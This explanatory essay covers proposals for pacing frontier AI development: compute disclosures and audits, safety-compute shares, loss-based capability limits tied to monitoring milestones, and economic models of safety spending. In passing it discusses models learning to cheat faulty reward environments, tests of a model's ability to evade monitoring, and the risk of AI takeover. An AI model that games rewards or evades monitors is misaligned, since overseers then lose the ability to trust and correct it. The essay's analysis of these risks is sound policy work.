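Five days after his first essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with estimates that outsiders could use to follow a slowdown. The estimates cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12 percent.

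The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research and development compute, not of all its compute, much of which serves customers. Safety work would need more than five times as much compute to reach a third of the research and development total.

Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not measure the company's whole effort on safety. This is a fair defence, since a team studying how a model reasons may need many skilled people and few chips. But Anthropic's own figures show AI taking over more of the research, and the defence will weaken as compute replaces human labour.

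One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 units of compute every week and all other research drops from 94 units to 44 when a large training run ends, the safety share doubles from 6 to 12 percent without anyone doing more safety work. The estimate came from Anthropic alone, and its staff decided which jobs counted as safety. It was still more useful than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge because Anthropic specified what the percentage was a share of and which dates it covered. Anthropic expected its figures to change if labs agreed to slow down, and planned to let the embedded evaluators monitor them.

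### Auditing a lab's chips

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, want such figures to be regular and independently checked. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure in four steps:

1. **Logging.** The lab records every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. For research jobs it also records the code and data. If an AI agent starts further jobs, the log links them to that agent.
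2. **Classification.** Staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, so that an hour on a faster chip counts for more. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. They also estimate how many chips were idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the errors. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, which it picks at random in proportion to the compute they used.
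4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is a fairly powerful check that takes little work. If a lab had mislabelled 10 percent of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled only 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capability research from its description.

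Dean and Larsen want false reports to have consequences. Labs could begin by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires. Later the figures could go into financial disclosures, or a regulator could demand them directly. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown if a lab was determined to cheat, for example by running experiments on someone else's chips. They argue that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reported using 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent.

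### From two thirds to one fifth

Disclosure alone does not slow AI development. The second half of the plan is to move compute out of capability research, which Dean and Larsen illustrate with a hypothetical lab. The table shows what percentage of the lab's compute goes to each use. The capability row includes the small part of the compute for serving customers whose output the lab uses for training.

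| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Under the plan, capability research loses 46 percentage points of the company's compute, of which 32 go to serving customers and 7 to safety and other research. Most of the compute moved can therefore still earn money, which makes the plan easier for a company to accept. Safety and similar work starts with about 6 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's real figure for July, and ends with about 35 percent, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted. Safety's share rises mainly because capability research shrinks.

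The slowdown would be temporary. According to You's figures, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If the lab's compute grew that fast, a fifth of the new total would exceed the original two thirds after about 10 months. In their blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for very rapid improvement once AI can develop better AI by itself. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable agreement.

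METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so labs must be getting more out of the compute they have. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Rules that apply only to training runs above that size would miss them. A cap on all capability compute is harder to avoid, because it also covers the experiments that make training more efficient and the AI agents that run them. But even under such a cap, better methods could still produce more from the same compute.

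### Work that serves both ends

Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A project that makes a model more truthful by teaching it more facts would therefore count toward the 20 percent cap on capability research. The US government did the reverse in 2008, when officials presented 246 nanotechnology projects as a safety investment because each was somewhat relevant to risk.

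Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue for a strict rule on what counts as capability research. They consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that does not. Labs would have an incentive to redescribe their projects, so the rule has to work even if they try. Counting everything a lab does as capability research would be the simplest rule and impossible to evade, but it would leave no protected compute for safety. They therefore allow exceptions for narrowly defined safety and product work, and would drop these if auditors found them too hard to judge. They largely ignore jobs that need little compute.

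This should prevent most relabelling, but it would also hurt safety somewhat. Researchers whose safety methods also make models more useful would have to compete with capability teams for a smaller pool of chips. Some would probably move to topics that are easier to classify, whether or not those topics matter more.

### Minimum shares for safety

In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested another way around the classification problem. At least 70 percent of a lab's compute would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would have to go to "transparent" safety work, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the lab had published the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use this compute on a valuable improvement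 if its competitors could copy it as soon as it was published. But some safety research, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish, so the exceptions would matter a great deal.

The group called its proposals tentative and offered these percentages as examples, without deriving them from an estimate of what safety research would require. It also suggested allowing labs to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In principle, it preferred a limit on risk that independent assessors would enforce. One example was to keep the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe below 1 percent a month. A monthly risk of 1 percent would add up to about 11 percent over a year. Nobody can yet measure such a risk with much accuracy.

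In November, the forum contributor ptd (2026) proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that labs commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 169. ptd tried to justify the quarter by comparison with nuclear power, where, by this account, at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost often goes on safety. The comparison is loose, because building a concrete containment structure is not research. But tying the share to a capability score would make it grow as the danger grew, unlike a flat percentage.

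### Pachocki's limit and its milestone

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well OpenAI's models predict text and argues that all developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. He suggested a condition based on milestones rather than on shares of computing power.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers then test the model on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −log *p* is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

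OpenAI took the test text from its own private code. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. According to The Rupture Brief, models began to solve open mathematical problems at a score of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be.

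Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable as models improved. After the first limit, the industry would agree on others.

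Monitoring already depends heavily on AI. According to IT之家, Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer checks, and pass only about 50 to people. Meeting a milestone would therefore require showing that both the monitoring models and the models they watch can be trusted.

The public presumably wants evidence that the next model will be safe, and Pachocki's proposal comes closer to providing it than any fixed share of computing power would. But the proposal does not specify the first limit, the test that would prove the milestone had been met, or who would judge the result. The scientists who called for risk research on dangerous pathogens in 2014 left a similar gap.

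There may also be little time to fill this gap. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of test text.

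### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, although labs normally keep such curves secret. He also found three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these problems.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

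A lab could also manipulate the measure. Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, which would let the lab stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing.

His last objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If labs could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A model can learn to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and it reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

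Comparing labs is difficult too. David Manheim, a forum critic of the proposal, explained that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −log *p* of 100 each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 140 scores 0.71 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but the labs would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

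Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also wanted "other measurements", so their positions are similar. Both men work for companies that might gain if the chosen measure constrained a competitor first, which is a good reason for someone else to choose it. Kaplan's test of whether a model can evade monitoring seems the most valuable addition because it comes closest to measuring the milestone itself, while the other measures show only how urgent the milestone is.

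It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after the threshold has been set. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

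### What labs and governments have adopted

By early December 2026 labs had mostly adopted the proposals that involve sharing information.

| Proposal | Adopted so far |
|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside labs | Anthropic has started |
| Publishing the division of research compute | Anthropic, for one week in July |
| Independent audits of compute use | No lab has announced this |
| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI and Anthropic |
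| A minimum safety share, or a cap on capability compute | No lab or government has announced this |
| Common capability limits with a safety milestone | No lab or government has announced this |

The US government has encouraged some of this. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that labs agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer. Amodei writes that the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures requires a lab to slow down or spend more on safety research.

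### Critics on both sides

Some critics reject any slowdown, or distrust the companies asking for one. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's talk of safety is part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for caution, which is a reason to want outside audits but does not make its evidence wrong. Such audits would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

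Leicht accepts pacing AI but thinks it would be a blunder to halt development and restart later from a worse position. He compares pacing to flattening the curve in an epidemic. Governments would allow fast progress but slow it down whenever institutions could not cope with it.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He thinks such a fast transition would probably kill everyone, and notes that governments could stop the labs or the labs could choose to stop. If he is right about the timing, a milestone that takes several years to define and reach would not protect anyone unless development stopped in the meantime.

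A halt would still require much of the same monitoring. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers. To check that none of that compute was secretly used to train a new model, inspectors would need the kind of logs and audits that Dean and Larsen propose.

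## Arguments for and against tying safety research to capability research

The proposals for pacing AI differ over what to measure and who should enforce it, but nearly all of them assume that safety research ought to keep up with capability research. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A technology can do more harm as it becomes more capable.
2. Safety knowledge takes time to build, so researchers who wait for the danger to appear will finish too late.
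3. Developers spend too little on safety if left alone, because other people share the benefit and rivals overtake anyone who slows down.
4. A promise to spend a stated share on safety is one that outsiders can check.

If all four premises hold, governments have good reason to demand more safety research and to demand it early. But they do not show what share of the budget safety should get. A technology that becomes ten times as powerful may not cost ten times as much to make safe. For example, Curtiss's weakened bacterium served many different recombinant DNA experiments, and he did not have to build a new one each time the field's budget grew.

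### Differential technological development

The general idea is older than the calls for a share of AI budgets. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban probably could not stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. For something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

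Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Besides delaying technologies that increase risk, they suggest advancing three kinds that reduce it. One of the co-authors, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a separate book chapter, explains the differences:

- **Safety technologies** change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station.
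- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it is. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would be one.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

Sandbrink and colleagues present this as one of several considerations in governing a technology. It is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, which the researchers think is sometimes possible.

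Differential development is about the order in which technologies arrive, while a call for comparable effort is about spending. A country could put a third of its budget into safety and still develop the dangerous technology before the safeguards. Sandberg's best example of the right order is encryption. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the codes in use today, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to introduce codes that it could not break. If they finish before such a computer is built, it hardly matters whether they spend a third of the quantum computing budget.

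Safety measures added late often work badly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks and, according to one account Sandberg cites, may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg also points out that speeding up protection takes less agreement than holding back a danger. Suppose 20 laboratories could each carry out a harmful project, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Likewise, if each of 20 funders has only a 5 percent chance of recognizing the value of a good safety project, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will fund it.

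### More capability, more harm?

The first premise leaves out the harm a capable technology prevents. Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) to arrive early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks. Delaying a useful technology also harms people, such as patients who die before a cure exists.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) has calculated how much risk people should accept for such benefits. In slides for a talk, he considers an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should accept a 33 percent risk. Under the more cautious assumption that each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates, people should accept a risk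 of about 25 percent even under this assumption, because it makes no difference to each person whether cancer or AI kills them.

These figures compare developing AI with never having it. Most calls for comparable effort would delay it by a year or two at most, or not at all. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, so if an AI would halve death rates, each year of delay would mean the deaths of about 0.4 percent of people who would otherwise have survived that year. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if the safety work done in that year cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting years of life would favour delay more, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. The case for safety research therefore holds even if AI's benefits are large, but those benefits mean that anyone who proposes a delay should say how much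 risk it would remove.

Other critics think that safety research is too weak a response to some technologies and that nobody should build them, as Adamala and colleagues argued about mirror bacteria. Sandberg's survey of past bans found none that was completely effective, but bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because there is little demand for it. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code.

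Mirror bacteria meet the conditions about facilities and demand, at least for now. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, but many people want it. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that the top companies should not use their computing power to improve their models. If he is right, giving safety a third of the research budget would still leave two thirds for work that should not happen. Even if companies stopped that work, governments would need some of the research to monitor the halt.

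### Starting before the danger arrives

The second premise assumes that researchers can learn about a hazard in advance. LeCun denied this for AI, comparing the task to making a turbojet safe in 1930. Sandberg discusses the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Hardly anyone knows what a technology will do while it is new and easy to steer, and it is hard to change by the time they find out. In the 1960s, for example, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

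A technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from one of its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. A more contagious virus is also plainly more dangerous. Where none of these conditions applies, early research may be wasted, and funders should keep some money for later.

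A shortage of trained people is a more immediate problem. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said in the summer of 2026 that the organization could raise enough money but could not find enough staff. METR had 35 people and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of her interview with Business Insider. She still thought a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into governance, testing and research on risks.

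Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has trouble distributing its money. In May 2026 it expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants that year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff, estimated that each new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to spend.

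Readers of the post were sceptical. One named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups did not want to depend on a single funder, some would spend the extra money on less valuable work, and others were waiting for someone to look at their plans. Another reader estimated that there were about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 people working on AI safety, or one for every 28, and wondered why that was not enough. The post was a job advertisement, so it is not neutral evidence of a staff shortage. But Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at the same organisation when it was called Open Philanthropy, had earlier reported finding surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. That suggests a shortage of good ideas, or of people to lead them, as well as of grantmakers.

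This is a good argument against raising the safety share overnight, but a weaker one against promising a higher share in advance, since students and universities will train for jobs they expect to exist. For this reason, Casagrande asked for only 0.1 percent of an institute's budget for biosafety research, and requested more over the years. An AI lab can also assign more copies of a model to safety work, although people still have to judge what the copies produce.

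Philanthropy is also an unsteady source of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of donations, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the frontier labs lost 80 percent of their value within two years. The main funders of AI safety have much of their wealth in AI, so safety money would shrink too. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter, because AI would probably be advancing more slowly then. Safety funding therefore already rises and falls with the industry to some extent, although nobody chose the ratio between them.

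### Why developers underinvest

Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company. Society would gain far more than the measure costs, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Bostrom made the same point on a larger scale when he called reducing existential risk a global public good. Competition adds to the pressure to spend less on safety. When Mills wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and needed steadily better models to justify their valuations.

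Optimists, including President Trump, reply that companies can face civil or even criminal liability if their products are unsafe. This argument is strong for common, moderate harms. If courts make the company in the example pay for all the damage, it will buy the safety measure without a quota. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and the worst disasters might leave no court to sue it in, so liability does not cover the largest and rarest harms. A required share would do the most good if it counted only research on those harms, because companies already have reasons to pay for much of the other safety research.

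Competition does not always win. The biologists of 1974 put off their own experiments, though few of them had anything to sell yet.

### Money spent and safety gained

A commitment to spend a certain share of resources on safety research can be checked only partly. Officials diverted money from reactor safety and relabelled nanotechnology projects, and even a perfect audit of a lab's compute would show only how much effort the lab had made. Defenders of a share can answer that nobody can promise a discovery, so developers can commit only to effort in advance. That is true, but it is also a reason to publish the results, so that others can judge how good the work was.

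Results can mislead as well, as Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* when they compared safety benchmarks with a single ability score for each model. To get that score, they put the results of 12 general tests into a table, *B*, with all the tests on the same scale, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination is called the first principal component, or PC₁, and the score of model *i* is:

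ability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

That one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. MT-Bench, the conversation test, had an 80 percent correlation with training compute and about as strong a correlation with ability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, both correlations were about 62 percent. For comparison, maths scores on the two main American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

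Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for "differential safety progress", meaning safety improvements beyond those that come from more capable models. This applies Bostrom's idea to single research projects. They found it hard to guess beforehand which benchmarks would be independent of capability, so they recommend that researchers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. But a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety, and a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything useful. A correlation across finished models also cannot measure how much one safety project contributed to capability.

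How much spillovers matter depends on where the safety money comes from. Suppose each unit spent on safety advances capability as much as 0.3 units of capability spending would. A programme that spends 10 units on safety and 90 on capability then has an effective capability effort of 93 units. The table shows the effect of raising the safety share to one third.

| | Safety | Capability | Effective capability effort | Change |
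|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 93 | |
| One third, same total | 33.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 | −18% |
| One third, capability unchanged | 45 | 90 | 103.5 | +11% |

When safety research also advances capabilities, funding it with new money speeds the technology up. Funding it with money taken from capability research still slows the technology down, but by less than the cut alone would.

Safety gains can also encourage riskier use. Drivers with antilock brakes went faster on a test course, though not on real roads. If a new monitoring system halves the number of accidents AI agents cause per task, and a company responds by giving the agents three times as many tasks, total accidents rise by half. The change may still be worthwhile, because customers get three times as much work done. But a regulator concerned about total accidents would need to limit them directly, which a spending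 share does not do.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

None of this says how large the share should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives an answer for a whole country. In his model, people face a one-time risk of extinction about 10 years away. They can spend part of their income on reducing it, which leaves less to consume now but makes them more likely to enjoy the rest of their lives. At the best level of spending,

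*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of national income.

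Jones's full calculation gives much higher figures. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which no amount of money can remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The table shows the best annual spending for the baseline and several variations.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
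| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the baseline, people would give up almost a sixth of their income for a decade to reduce the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. That seems extreme, but Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. He concedes there is little reason to think that was the right amount.

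Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the value for each assumption at random from a range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, which happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else stays the same, people should spend nothing.

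The weak point is that nobody has measured how effective the spending is. In the simulations, Jones guesses that every value from useless to almost completely effective is equally likely. The shortage of safety researchers matters because spending removes no risk if nobody is available to do the work.

The answer is also a share of GDP, not of a research budget. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 290 times what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI from its main donor in 2026. It is about a fifth of the $1.4 trillion a year that the Goldman Sachs estimate implies for AI as a whole. The model therefore supports spending far more on safety than anyone does now, but it doesn't support spending one third, or any other particular fraction, of a lab's budget. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

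### Gan's model of compute

Such a tax would fall on capability research and paying customers alike. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which of the two should give up compute for safety. The lab in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts, and the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI on the way. The chance of this in any month is

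hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

The variable *h* is the danger of spending a month with a model of a given capability, and *k* is the danger of each further step in capability. Both change as the models improve. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Slowing down adds months of exposure to *h* but gives *S* more time to grow before each step.

A regulator tries to minimize total risk within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival might reach it first.

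Customers lose service if they give up the compute, but they also lose if capability research gives it up. Halving the research share delays the end of the process by 4.1 months, so customers wait longer for the best models and for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes. Which loss is smaller depends on how much of the lab's compute can serve customers after that point. If it is more than 63.5 percent, finishing on time is valuable and customers should give up the compute. If it is less, capability research should give up some as well.

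The threshold depends on the circumstances. Capability research is always the cheaper source if the regulator lets customers lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent. It is also cheaper if the lab starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in its 2026 accounts went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that was safety research and other internal work, so the comparison with the 64 percent figure is approximate.

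If customers pay and most of the safety work is done early, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that risk to 40 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the same policy reduces it to 14 percent. The result about who should pay is the same in both cases, so it is more useful than either probability.

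Gan's assumptions can also be used to estimate how the demand for one third would affect customers. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of total compute, safety needs 25 percent to make up a third of research compute, which leaves 25 percent for customers. By Gan's formula, customers would lose about 25 percent of their services, more than twice the limit. The largest constant safety share that can come out of customers' compute without exceeding the limit is 14.8 percent, or about 23 percent of research compute. Because returns diminish, almost tripling the safety share from 5 percent to that level speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

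Gan also finds that a regulator who sets constant shares before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knows. This doesn't hold when safety work also advances capability, because the spillovers change how much customers lose under each rule.

### Fixed shares and milestone conditions

A fixed share requires a developer to do a certain amount of safety work, while a milestone condition requires it to reach a particular safety result. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the result will cost. The research programme described earlier, with a budget of 100 that doubles every year, could use a one-third share to pay for a safety result costing 60 before the danger point, but not one costing 200. A milestone condition would therefore cause no delay if the result cost 60. If it cost 200, a share alone would let the developer go ahead without the result,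 while a milestone condition would make it wait about two months if it moved its whole budget to safety, or six months if safety kept only its third.

The milestone condition corrects for a wrong guess about the cost. It also gives the developer a reason to spend safety money well, because relabelling other projects as safety research would not meet the milestone.

Making capability research wait for a safety milestone depends on choosing a good test for that milestone. If regulators had chosen a high score on MT-Bench, a company could have met it by training a bigger model, and the condition would have encouraged the capability research it was meant to restrain. If the test is impossible to pass, the condition becomes a ban that nobody openly decided on, and a rival outside the agreement may reach the dangerous capability first.

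A developer can spend a fixed share of its budget on safety from the start and also accept a milestone condition once the danger becomes serious. The fixed share is most useful in the early years, when the hazard is too poorly understood for anyone to write a good test for the milestone, because it pays for the research needed to write one.
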